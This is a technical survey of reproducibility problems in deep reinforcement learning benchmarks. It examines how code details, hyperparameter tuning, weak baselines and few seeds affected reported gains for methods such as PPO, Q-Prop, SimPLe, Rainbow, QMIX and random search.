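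This finding doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues, because TRPO wasn't one of the six methods compared. Most of the methods that did badly had nothing to keep the new policy close to the old one, whereas TRPO and PPO both limit that change. Together, the two studies suggest that limiting the size of updates improves performance, but that PPO's particular way of limiting them matters less than the code around it. The comparison also favored PPO, because the other formulas were run with settings chosen for PPO.

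### A mathematical idea that got the credit

Engstrom and colleagues studied an algorithm whose main idea contributed less than people thought. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) examined a family of methods whose main idea seems to have contributed nothing on the standard tasks. That idea was elegant and its theory was correct, so the case bears on Nair's complaint about mathematical ideas.

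Policy-gradient methods estimate from sampled actions which way to change the policy, and the estimates are noisy. A standard remedy is to subtract a reference value from each action's estimated return. Statisticians and RL researchers call this reference value a baseline, which has nothing to do with baselines in the sense of older methods. If it depends only on the situation, subtracting it reduces the noise and leaves the average estimate unchanged. Around 2017, several papers let the reference value depend on the action too. The estimate then becomes

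(Â − φ) · ∇log π + ∇E[φ]

where Â is the estimated advantage of the action, φ is the reference value, and ∇log π is the direction that makes the action more likely. The second term corrects for the dependence on the action, so that the estimate is still right on average. These papers reported less noise and faster learning.

Tucker and colleagues split the noise in policy gradient estimates into three parts, which come from what happens after an action, which action the agent samples, and which states it visits. A baseline that depends on the action can reduce only the noise from sampling actions. They measured all three parts on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. With plain discounted returns, the noise from what happens after an action was so large that even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have made little difference. With the advantage estimates that TRPO normally uses, a perfect one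 would have helped, but the ones that neural networks learned were no better than ordinary baselines.

The published methods had done so well because of details in their code. One of them, Q-Prop, divided the first term of the formula by its standard deviation but left the correction term unscaled. This mismatch made the estimate systematically wrong, or biased, but also less noisy. When Tucker and colleagues scaled both terms equally, as the theory required, Q-Prop only performed as well as TRPO. The version with the mismatch beat both TRPO and the corrected Q-Prop on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with ten seeds each.

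A second method appeared to cut the noise by up to a factor of a million. Its value function was undertrained, and adding an ordinary reference value to the same code reduced the noise about as much. The robot-control code for a third method measured the noise of an estimate that neither of the compared methods used, and a separate bug meant that the two methods used different advantage estimates. The new method's improvement disappeared when these errors were fixed.

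Q-Prop's higher scores were real, and other people could have reproduced them with the published code, but the paper's explanation for them was wrong. A researcher who built on its action-dependent reference values would have been developing the wrong part of the method. Tucker and colleagues could discover this only because all three teams had released their code. Four of Q-Prop's five designers, including Levine, co-wrote the correction, so the field could correct itself to some extent.

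Tucker and colleagues also proposed an improvement to the value function. The standard tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, so little reward is left to collect near the end, but most value functions don't account for the time remaining. They had the network predict an average reward per step and multiplied it by the discounted time left. TRPO with this change did better than the other versions they tested on three MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds each. The correction is sensible, but it works because the benchmark cuts off episodes at a fixed time, and it would have nothing to correct on a task with no time limit.

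### Do good Atari settings carry over?

The experiments so far all used simulated robots. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) studied Atari games in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. They did about 108,000 training runs to find out when a setting that is good in one situation is also good in another. They varied 12 kinds of hyperparameter in two descendants of DQN, on 26 games, with five seeds for each combination.

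Obando-Ceron and colleagues begin with an example of how much training length matters. Rainbow's designers had chosen its hyperparameters for the standard 200 million frames. In 2019, another group introduced a method called SimPLe and argued for testing it after only 100,000 actions, or 400,000 frames, to see which agents learn quickly. SimPLe beat Rainbow on this short test. Hado van Hasselt, one of Rainbow's designers, and two colleagues then adjusted Rainbow's hyperparameters for short training but otherwise kept the algorithm the same. The resulting agent, Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), beat SimPLe. Obando-Ceron and colleagues remark that one could call Rainbow "overly-tuned to the 200M benchmark" and DER overly tuned to the short one.

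To test this more widely, they trained DER and a similar agent, DrQ(ε), for both 400,000 and 40 million frames. The best settings for one agent were mostly the best for the other, which is unsurprising given their similarity, but the best settings for short training were mostly not the best for long training. For instance, the narrowest image-processing layers gave the worst results in short training and the best in long training. Updating the network after every action worked best in short training, but updating it after every sixth action worked much better in long training.

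Good settings also differed between games. In long training, DrQ(ε) did best with batches of four stored steps on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, but did worst with them on nearly every other game. Gopher had the most extreme results. DER normally uses a ten-step lookahead to estimate future rewards, and cutting this to one step raised its Gopher score about 28-fold. Changing the batch size or the discount factor raised it about 4.5-fold. A typical gain from tuning would be much smaller, because Gopher is an unusual game and DER's defaults were chosen for training a hundredth as long.

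Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that settings transfer worst between games, but part of that result may come from how they measure it. They rank each value of a hyperparameter against the others in each situation, take the difference between its best and worst rank, and average these differences over all the values. A score of 0 means that the ranking never changes. The comparison between games covers 26 games, while the comparisons between agents and between lengths of training cover only two each. The gap between the best and worst of 26 ranks will usually be larger than the gap between two, even if a setting is equally consistent in both cases, and one odd game is enough to widen it. The individual examples are therefore better evidence that games differ than the overall score is.

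These findings suggest that tuning an agent to the Atari benchmark also fits it to the benchmark's conventions, including the length of training, and that it may lose its advantage when those change. But if every game favours different settings, Rainbow's use of the same settings for all 57 games limits overfitting, because a compromise can't fit any single game very closely.

### More hyperparameters and more sensitivity

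In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted the hyperparameters of well-known algorithms, leaving out those that describe the network's structure. Their count is the best available answer to whether methods gained hyperparameters over time.

| Algorithm | Year in their list | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1989 | 3 |
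| DQN | 2013 | 16 |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 25 |
| PPO | 2017 | 24 |
| SAC | 2018 | 22 |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 34 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 41 |

Rainbow has 25 settings here, compared with the twelve that Hessel and colleagues listed, because this count includes all those inherited from DQN. The counts are approximate, since some come from papers and others from the documentation of popular programs. Even so, the number clearly rose among the Atari methods, roughly doubling from DQN to Agent57.

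Adkins and colleagues also defined a measure of how much an algorithm relies on separate tuning for each environment. They first put all scores on a common scale, where 0 is the 5th percentile of all results on a task and 1 is the 95th. The sensitivity Φ is then

Φ = (average score with the best setting for each task) − (average score of the best single setting for all tasks)

Suppose an algorithm is tested on two tasks with two settings. The first setting scores 0.9 and 0.3 on the tasks, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuned separately for each task, the algorithm scores 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.85. The best single setting is the second, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is the difference between the two averages, 0.20.

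They applied this to PPO and six variants that normalize some quantity during training. Researchers often recommend such normalization because it should make an algorithm easier to tune. The team tried 625 settings of each version, with five values for each of four hyperparameters, on five MuJoCo robot tasks rebuilt in a faster simulator called Brax. They ran every setting 200 times on every task, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. With so many runs per setting, lucky seeds can explain very little of the differences.

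None of the six variants both raised the score and lowered the sensitivity. The three that normalize advantages raised both. The score rose more than the sensitivity in the variant that rescales advantages within each small batch of data, but less than the sensitivity in the two that rescale them by the range of recent returns.

By the definition of Φ, an algorithm's score with one setting for all tasks equals its separately tuned score minus its sensitivity. If sensitivity rises by more than the tuned score, as it does for the two variants, the score with a single setting falls. These variants therefore look better than plain PPO in a paper that tunes for each robot separately, and worse in a paper that uses the same setting for all five. The variant that works batch by batch scores higher than plain PPO under both approaches.

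This is an example of what Nair described, in which a change raises the benchmark score by giving researchers more to tune. Adkins and colleagues say that several performance improvements may result from "an increased reliance on hyperparameter tuning". But they tested variants of only one algorithm, and the two clearest cases come from DreamerV3, which appeared in 2023, just after the period this report covers. They didn't measure the sensitivity of Rainbow, SAC or TRPO, so their study can't tell us whether the famous improvements of 2015 to 2022 also came from more tuning.

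Some of their results also conflict with those of Andrychowicz and colleagues, who found that normalizing observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. In Brax it made almost no difference. PPO averaged 2,306 on HalfCheetah with the normalization and 2,312 without it, using the same hyperparameters. Normalizing advantages batch by batch helped in Brax, but Andrychowicz and colleagues saw little effect from it. Although both teams studied PPO on robots with the same names, their programs differ in many ways, so the new simulator may not be the cause of the conflicting results.

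### Why sensitivity doesn't prove overfitting

When results are sensitive to settings and code details, researchers can overfit to a benchmark by tuning them, but a large gain from one of these choices may still carry over to other tasks. Observation normalization might help on most tasks whose inputs have very different scales, and small initial actions might suit most robots. Engstrom and colleagues trace PPO's lead to such details, which shows that researchers credited the wrong part of the program, but not that the lead would vanish on a new task.

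In their 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting an algorithm's score against each hyperparameter to understand the algorithm, but warn against using these plots to support claims of record performance. A reasonable value is easy to pick when the curve is nearly flat over a wide range and difficult to pick when it has a narrow peak. But a curve for HalfCheetah can't show whether the peak is in the same place on other tasks.

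The measure Φ comes closer because it compares the best settings on different tasks, but it covers only the tasks in the experiment. A method could have a sensitivity of zero, with one setting that is best on all five robots, and still fail on everything else because the whole field had tuned it to those five. A very sensitive method could also be useful everywhere, as long as its users can tune it again for each new task. That tuning would take a lot of compute, and the published scores would overstate how well the method works with default settings, but its advantage would carry over to new tasks.

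A direct test for overfitting would choose a setting on some tasks and score it on others. Adkins and colleagues repeated their sensitivity analysis five times, leaving out a different robot each time, and the variants mostly kept their positions relative to PPO. But they didn't check whether the best setting for four robots also scored well on the fifth. Their 4.3 million runs already contain the data for that check, at least for one small family of simulated robots.

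## Replications that gave older methods equal tuning

A method that is sensitive to its settings can look bad if researchers don't tune them, so some published gains may come from a poorly tuned baseline. From 2019 onward, several groups checked this by tuning the baselines properly and repeating the comparisons.

Other kinds of replication don't detect unequal tuning. Rerunning the published code with new seeds shows whether the original result was lucky, and reimplementing the method from the paper shows whether the description is complete. Neither changes how the baseline was tuned, so an unfair comparison will still replicate.

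Equal tuning is also hard to arrange because researchers can equalize the number of settings tried, the data each agent sees, the computing time or the code-level tricks, and these goals can conflict. If two methods each get 200 trials, for instance, the one with six hyperparameters gets a more thorough search than the one with twelve.

### SimPLe and Rainbow

The best-documented case is the comparison between SimPLe and Rainbow. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced SimPLe, which trains a large neural network to predict the next screen and reward of an Atari game, then trains a PPO agent inside this simulation. The agent takes about 100,000 steps in the real game, just under two hours of play, and 15.2 million in the simulation.

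Kaiser and colleagues reported that SimPLe learned faster than a "highly tuned" Rainbow on almost all of 26 games. Rainbow needed at least twice as much play to reach SimPLe's score on more than half of them, and more than ten times as much on Freeway.

SimPLe's developers spent considerable time tuning Rainbow, but only on the game Pong and for runs of a million steps, ten times as long as the test. They also chose the 26 games after seeing results, keeping those on which either SimPLe or their version of Rainbow did better than random play. This excluded any game that only a better-tuned Rainbow could have learned. Later papers used the same 26 games, and the test became known as Atari 100k.

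Rainbow's standard settings suit long training. The agent collects 20,000 steps, a fifth of the test, before it starts learning, and then updates its network once every four steps. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, let it start learning after 1,600 steps, update after every step, and look 20 steps ahead instead of three. They also used a smaller network and a higher learning rate. The resulting agent, DER, ran with five seeds per game. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was roughly 25% ahead by 100,000. DER led in 17 of the 26 games according to the paper's text, but in 16 according to the scores in its appendix.

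Van Hasselt and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this. Replayed experience is an exact record of what happened in the game, while a learned model of the game contains errors. If both start from the same real situations, an agent shouldn't learn more from the model than from the record. The researchers argued that learned models should help more when an agent uses them to plan its next move.

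In tests of which changes mattered, returning Rainbow to one update every four steps hurt performance more than shortening its look-ahead. Using larger batches of stored steps at the old update frequency didn't make up for the missing updates. So most of the improvement came from updating Rainbow more often on the same data.

Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, reached the same diagnosis by counting updates. Standard Rainbow makes one update for every four steps in the game. If SimPLe updated at the same frequency while training in its simulated version of the game, it would make about 126 times as many updates per real step as Rainbow. Kielak raised Rainbow's rate 32-fold, to eight updates per step, adjusted a few related settings, and called the resulting agent Overtrained Rainbow, or OTRainbow.

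Changing Rainbow's settings raised its median score about ninefold, from 2.3% of the human level in the version Kaiser and colleagues tuned to 20.4% in OTRainbow. SimPLe's median was 10.2%. On Freeway, SimPLe's showcase game, the original Rainbow baseline scored 0.1 points, SimPLe 16.7 and OTRainbow 25. OTRainbow also trained in less than a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

### A draw, not a reversal

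Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DER with the scores in the first draft of the SimPLe paper. For the final version, Kaiser and colleagues trained the network that imitates the game five times as long, and many of SimPLe's scores rose too. The table compares both retuned Rainbows with those final scores. SimPLe's figures differ between the rows because the two papers used different scores for human and random play.

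| Retuned agent | Games won (Rainbow–SimPLe) | Median (Rainbow / SimPLe) | Mean (Rainbow / SimPLe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 13–13 | 16% / 13% | 29% / 33% |
| OTRainbow | 13–13 | 20% / 10% | 29% / 37% |

Rainbow and SimPLe each score higher on half the games. Rainbow has the higher median, but SimPLe has the higher mean because it does extremely well on a few games, such as Crazy Climber, where it scores about 200%. Castro wrote in 2025 that a properly tuned Rainbow was "significantly stronger" than SimPLe, but that fits the first draft's scores better than the final ones.

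Kaiser and colleagues acknowledged in their final version that the retuned Rainbows were "on a par" with SimPLe, but their abstract still claimed that SimPLe beats the best model-free algorithms, which don't learn to predict the game, in most games. SimPLe was the first to show that an agent can learn many Atari games almost entirely inside a learned simulation of them, but its advantage in learning speed over older methods had disappeared.

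Evidence for this explanation was available earlier. Kielak points out that in 2018 Zacharias Holland and colleagues gave DQN extra updates in a similar comparison and found that a learned model brought no advantage over it.

Kielak also retested Episodic Backward Update (EBU), which replays whole episodes from the end to the start so that information about a reward quickly reaches the actions that led to it. EBU had beaten standard DQN on 20 of the 25 games in Kielak's sample. When he let DQN update after every step instead of every fourth, EBU beat it on only 14. If EBU and DQN were equally good, EBU would win at least 14 games about a third of the time, and at least 20 about once in 500 times. Kielak concluded that most recent advances in data efficiency came from extra updates, but he had retested only two methods.

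### A hundred runs per game

Researchers soon reported higher scores on Atari 100k for several newer agents, mostly from three or five runs per game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, retrained five of the best-known agents 100 times on each of the 26 games. The total, including some extra runs, was 18,200 training runs and at least 2,400 days of computing on a graphics processor.

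All five agents (DER, OTRainbow, DrQ, CURL and SPR) build on Rainbow. The last three mainly change how the network learns to process images. DrQ trains on slightly altered copies of each screen, CURL trains the network to recognize two altered copies as the same screen, and SPR trains it to predict its own internal representation of future screens. Agarwal and colleagues mostly kept the published hyperparameters, so they tested the effects of luck and scoring rules more than tuning.

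They also criticized the median, the usual summary on this benchmark. With 26 games, it depends only on the two games in the middle of the ranking, so an agent could drop to zero on its twelve worst games without changing it. The mean, by contrast, can change a lot because of one game, such as Crazy Climber. They recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on 26 games, the IQM is the average of the middle 130 of 260 scores.

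The interquartile mean (IQM) varies much less than the median from one set of runs to another. With the median, detecting a 25% improvement over SPR took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. Both took far fewer runs with the IQM. But the IQM rises little when a method masters a few very hard games and changes nothing else, because those scores may fall in the top quarter, which the IQM discards.

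With few runs, the median can also be too high or too low on average. For SPR, five runs gave a median about 0.03 higher than 100 runs did, on a scale where a human scores 1. SPR led DrQ with standard exploration settings by only about 0.08.

Some published rankings changed. OTRainbow had looked better than DER, but with more runs DER appeared to be the better agent. CURL had also looked better than DER, and its scores came from 20 runs per game, more than most. More runs would not have corrected that comparison, because the two agents were scored differently. CURL's designers tested each agent ten times during training and reported the best result, while DER's score came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it did far better than CURL.

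A sixth method, SUNRISE, shows the best-of-k effect in practice. Its designers tried eight settings on each game, with three runs per setting, and reported the best one. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this with DER by tuning a hyperparameter that had no effect, and found that the procedure could explain much of SUNRISE's improvement over DER. This is plausible because, by the formula for equally good settings, picking the best of eight three-run averages inflates each game's score by about 0.8 standard deviations.

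Other gains held up. With five runs per game, the 95% interval for the median lead of the modified DrQ over DER was 0.01 to 0.21, just excluding zero. SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more, so someone who stopped at ten runs might have dismissed a real improvement.

### Rechecking other benchmarks

Agarwal and colleagues then reanalysed scores from other benchmarks, mostly without training new agents. On the standard Atari test of 200 million frames, they compared DQN with C51, which predicts the whole range of possible future rewards instead of only their average. C51 is one of the six extensions in Rainbow, and researchers generally considered it much better than DQN. But the original DQN used an older optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights). When DQN used a newer optimizer, Adam, its uncertainty interval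 overlapped substantially with C51's. According to Castro, who studied this change with Johan Obando-Ceron in 2021, switching the optimizer alone improved DQN significantly. This result matters for Nair's claim because it involves the main Atari benchmark and one of its best-known advances.

The reanalysis also covered nine algorithms on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of control problems simulated in MuJoCo. Most did not consistently rank above the methods they were reported to beat. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that "a lot of the reported improvements are spurious", which is somewhat too strong, because overlapping intervals show only that the evidence for a difference is weak. Their own example of a real gain that small samples failed to confirm is SPR's lead over DER.

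On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, several published methods beat the older methods they were compared with in only 50–70% of run-to-run comparisons on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC beat PLR, which it was claimed to improve on, in only 40–50%. A figure of 60% can reflect a small but real gain, because noise makes the weaker method win some of the time.

### QMIX and its successors

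Multi-agent RL had a similar dispute about a family of mathematical improvements. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents QMIX, the popular method from the StarCraft benchmark SMAC. QMIX combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team. The combination must be monotonic, meaning that the team's value can't fall when one agent's value rises. Each agent can therefore choose its own best action, and the team still gets the highest estimated value.

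In some tasks, whether an action is good depends on what the other agents do at the same moment, and QMIX's monotonic formula can't always represent this. Later researchers therefore relaxed the monotonicity constraint in various ways. The newer methods can represent more kinds of teamwork, so in theory they should do at least as well as QMIX once they have learned enough.

*Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that earlier comparisons had given QMIX and its successors different code-level tricks. The paper gave all the methods a standard set and tested them on SMAC's hardest maps and on a task in which agents hunt prey. The value-based methods all scored higher than in earlier papers, and QMIX beat all its variants. Methods with a looser monotonicity constraint performed worse, with QMIX first, followed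 by QPLEX, WQMIX and LICA.

This result is one of the closest matches to Nair's complaint about academic taste. The newer methods had a sound mathematical motivation and were more complicated, but their lead over the simpler QMIX disappeared once all the methods used the same tricks. The finding covers only a few purely cooperative tasks, though, and a task that needs non-monotonic values might favour the newer methods. Using the same tricks is also not quite equal tuning, because a standard set that happened to suit QMIX best would produce a similar ranking.

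Researchers in cooperative multi-agent learning had largely ignored PPO, an older method. Most preferred off-policy methods like QMIX because they can reuse old data, and assumed that PPO would need too much experience. A second study, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), tested PPO on SMAC, the card game Hanabi, a football simulator and a simple world of moving particles. With simple modifications and little tuning, PPO's final performance was competitive with off-policy methods on all four.

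Nair named off-policy learning as one of the exciting ideas that didn't work out, and this result partly supports him. But the claim concerns final scores, and the main attraction of off-policy learning is that it needs less data to reach them. The same study suggests that PPO was also neglected because the usual settings from single-agent tasks often work badly with several agents. If so, earlier researchers who tried PPO with those settings would have seen a weak baseline even if they were careful.

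### Learning from recorded data

In the largest experiment on baseline tuning, Omi and colleagues used nearly a million GPU hours to train 162,864 offline RL policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Most combinations of algorithm and dataset got 200 hyperparameter trials.

The study doesn't include PPO, DQN, Rainbow or SAC. Half of its ten algorithms are imitation methods, which mainly copy the recorded behaviour instead of estimating future rewards. It also uses newer versions of the standard datasets, so it doesn't exactly repeat the original papers' experiments. It is useful here because every algorithm was tuned thoroughly and the study wasn't prompted by a paper whose results were already in doubt.

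Behaviour cloning (BC), which copies the recorded actions, often came near the bottom in an earlier comparison with less tuning for each dataset. After tuning, it ranked around the middle on continuous-control tasks. On the Atari datasets, a version that copies only the better recordings came first and plain BC came second, ahead of the more complex CQL, BCQ and Decision Transformer. Researchers who had compared a new method with a poorly tuned BC would have overestimated how much the extra complexity helped.

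The experiment also shows how much tuning can raise a baseline's score. The team tested six algorithms on 25 environments, with scores scaled so that the policy that generated the recorded data scores 1. With the default settings of a popular code library, the algorithms had an interquartile mean score of 0.47. After full tuning for each environment, they reached 0.93. A new method tuned for each task could therefore score about twice as high as an equally good baseline left at its defaults.

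Omi and colleagues then built better defaults by taking the middle values of the most successful settings on other environments. These scored 0.70 without tuning on the new environment. About half of the benefit of tuning therefore carried over to new environments, and the other half required tuning on each one. This estimate is more direct than most of the evidence on tuning, although it concerns offline algorithms and related tasks.

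Running more seeds could not replace tuning, because scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset (83% after the team removed extreme settings). On continuous-control tasks, 25 to 50 tuning trials were enough to get most of the available improvement in score, but the ranking of the algorithms kept changing after that, so a paper could tune every method fairly well and still rank them incorrectly.

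Equal tuning doesn't always help the older method. On these datasets, tuning put the newer IQL ahead of BCQ. CQL came last overall on continuous-control tasks, but this doesn't seem to be a fault in the replication, since the team got similar scores when they ran CQL's original code on most of the same tasks. On Atari datasets, CQL came third of five, so its ranking depended heavily on the data.

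Omi and colleagues cite a related study by Kang and colleagues, who varied 20 low-level choices in three offline methods and traced many of the reported gains to those choices. This extends the findings about PPO's code to offline RL.

### Did the retuners pick easy targets?

Researchers usually retune a baseline because a published comparison looks suspicious, and a paper confirming the original result would attract little attention. Gains that disappear after retuning are therefore probably more common among published replications than among RL papers in general. Retuning was especially promising in the SimPLe case because the test was short and the baseline had been tuned for longer training, so the baseline was likely to have room for improvement. Nobody has retuned the baselines in a random sample of RL papers, so no one can reliably estimate the share of gains that would disappear.

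The broader studies are less open to this objection because they started with a list of well-known methods. Their results are more mixed. On Atari 100k, the reported advantages of OTRainbow and CURL over DER did not hold up, while those of DrQ and SPR did. In offline RL, thorough tuning raised the ranking of simple imitation in some cases and of newer methods in others.

The people who repeat a comparison can also have an interest in the result. Van Hasselt and Hessel helped design Rainbow before they defended it against SimPLe. Max Schwarzer and Aaron Courville, two of the researchers who rescored the Atari 100k agents, had helped design SPR, whose gain survived the rescoring. The rescoring team published the individual runs, so anyone can check the calculation.

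Researchers who retune an old method can also overtune it. Kielak chose eight updates per step because that worked best, and does not mention using separate games to make the choice. He then compared OTRainbow with SimPLe's published scores, without retuning SimPLe. But luck and overtuning can hardly explain a ninefold increase in the median. Van Hasselt and colleagues say they did not attempt to tune exhaustively, and their result didn't depend on one precise value. Looking ahead 10 steps worked about as well as looking ahead 20, and even 5 steps gave scores comparable to SimPLe's.

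An overtuned baseline still provides useful evidence. If Rainbow can match SimPLe's score, however much tuning that takes, then the score doesn't require a learned model of the game. A tie reached this way doesn't show that Rainbow would match SimPLe on other tasks, or that SimPLe couldn't improve with similar effort. Such comparisons favor whichever method was tuned last, and SimPLe's later improvement turned DER's lead in games into a draw.

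Retuning an older method can show that a new idea didn't cause a gain, but it can't rule out overfitting. The retuned method may fit the benchmark as closely as its rival does, as the earlier comparison of DER's short and long training suggests.

The results of replications also depend on which tasks they use. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 12 from their 57 continuous-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about 24% of the sets. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different selections of Atari games and found that even the order of these two could change. A replication that uses only a few tasks can therefore overturn a correct ranking.

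Agents also improved on Atari 100k by more than a neglected baseline can explain. DER and OTRainbow had median scores of 16% and 20% of the human level. By 2023, according to Castro, some agents exceeded human performance with the same two hours of play. One was BBF, by Schwarzer and colleagues, who also trained it for longer to check that it wasn't overfit to the short test and could keep improving.

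## Very simple methods on the same benchmarks

Several groups went beyond retuning older methods and tried ones so simple that few people expected them to work. If a method with no neural network, or one that ignores what the robot is doing, scores about as well as deep RL on a task, a good score on that task doesn't require deep RL.

### Walking without a deep network

Deep RL methods usually choose a robot's actions with a multilayer neural network. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) replaced the network with a linear policy, which sets each joint's force to a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. They also tried a slightly richer radial-basis (RBF) policy, which passes the readings through many sine functions with fixed random weights and learns only the final weighted sum.

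They trained both policies with a method closely related to TRPO, using three seeds and the same step size on every task. They compared the results with scores from the OpenAI Gym website for neural networks trained with TRPO.

| Task | Linear | RBF | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
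| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The RBF policy beat the neural network on five of the six tasks with exploration noise switched off, but led on only three with the noise on. The linear policy still came close to the network on most tasks.

The standard tasks start the robot upright and in nearly the same position every time, so it only has to learn one repeated motion. A small push made the trained walkers fall, and they couldn't get up. Rajeswaran and colleagues then built harder versions in which the walker sometimes started on the ground. Policies that had looked similar on the standard task performed differently on the harder one. The linear policy learned to stand up and move forward but walked less efficiently, while an RBF policy with 500 sine functions did best, ahead of the neural network.

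### Random search, step by step

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the training as well. Their method, Augmented Random Search (ARS), has no value function and never works out which actions were good. It changes the policy's weights at random and checks whether the return for the whole episode goes up. The policy is linear, so on HalfCheetah, with 17 sensor readings and six joints, it has only 102 weights. They all start at zero, and the fullest version of ARS then repeats these steps:

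1. Draw N random changes to the weights, δ₁ to δ_N.
2. For each change, run one episode with the weights M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν sets the size of the change.
3. Rank the changes by the better of their two returns and keep the top b.
4. Move the weights toward the changes that helped: M ← M + α/(b·σ_R) · Σ(r₊ − r₋)δ. Here r₊ and r₋ are the two returns for each change, α is the step size, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the returns used in the update.
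5. Update the running averages that rescale each sensor reading to mean 0 and variance 1.

The next table shows the best average scores after a given amount of training. The ARS scores come from three seeds. Mania and colleagues estimated the others from graphs in the PPO and SAC papers, so those are approximate.

| Task | Steps | ARS | PPO | TRPO | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | 110 | 120 | – | – |
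| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | 2,300 | 2,000 | – | – |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | 1,900 | 0 | – | – |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | 3,500 | 1,000 | – | – |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | – | 1,250 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | – | 800 | 1,600 | 3,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | – | 1,800 | 6,500 | 11,500 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | – | 0 | 200 | 2,500 |

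ARS beat PPO on three of four tasks and SAC on two of four, but SAC got more than double ARS's score on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, ARS needed 8.1 million steps to reach a score that TRPO reached in 4.8 million. On Humanoid, its best setting averaged 11,600, the highest score that Mania and colleagues had seen.

Mania and colleagues also found a problem with the Humanoid scores in earlier papers. The task gives the robot a bonus of 5 points for every step on which it hasn't fallen, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps gets almost 5,000. Most of the 6,440 to 6,849 points in Rajeswaran and colleagues' comparison could come from staying upright. Because random search learned to stand still, Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training on the four tasks that have one, and restored it for the final scores.

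### A hundred seeds

ARS needs so little computation that Mania and colleagues could run their chosen settings on 100 new seeds. About 70% of runs succeeded on each task except Walker2d, where only 20% did. In some Humanoid runs, the agent learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or spin. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht adds that training on Humanoid was slow for almost a quarter of the seeds, even with settings the team thought were good.

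The Walker2d result illustrates how tuning can inflate a score. Mania and colleagues searched a separate grid of settings for each robot, with up to 192 combinations for Walker2d, and reported results from the same three seeds they had used to choose the settings. If runs are independent and a setting succeeds on 20% of seeds, it has a less than 1% chance of succeeding on all three. Among 192 such settings, the chance that at least one does is about 79%.

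The chosen HalfCheetah setting has ν = 0.03, which is not in the published grid, so either the team tried more values than they listed or the list contains a mistake.

Mania and colleagues report that adding step 3, which brought an extra hyperparameter to tune, cut the training Walker2d needed from 89,600 episodes to 24,000. They warn that enough tuning can make a method look more efficient than it is, and ask whether researchers should also count the episodes they use for tuning. In the abstract of the conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), they add that the usual assessment of performance on these benchmarks "is optimistic".

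### Moving to a fixed rhythm

A linear policy still reacts to the robot's position and speed. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed even that. In their method, each joint aims for an angle that follows a sine wave:

desired angle = a · sin(θ + φ) + b

The amplitude a, the offset b and the phase shift φ can differ between joints. The phase θ advances at one speed in the first half of the cycle and another in the second, and all joints share these two speeds. An automatic search chooses the values, about a dozen in total, using only each episode's return. Engineers call such a controller open-loop because the planned motion never depends on what is happening to the robot.

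Raffin and colleagues trained each method for a million steps with ten seeds. They kept the published settings for PPO, DDPG and SAC, except for one adjustment on Swimmer.

| Task | Sine waves | ARS | PPO | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 334 | 25 | 240 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 4,039 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 10,538 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 444 | 1,817 | 563 | 3,192 |
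| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 796 | 265 | 4,514 |

The sine waves beat PPO on three of the five tasks, but beat SAC only on Swimmer. The paper reports the same PPO score and standard error for Hopper and Walker2d, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. PPO's Walker2d score is also about half of what Mania and colleagues read from the PPO paper for the same number of steps, although the two comparisons used different versions of the task. The sine waves may therefore have matched PPO overall partly because the PPO baseline was weak.

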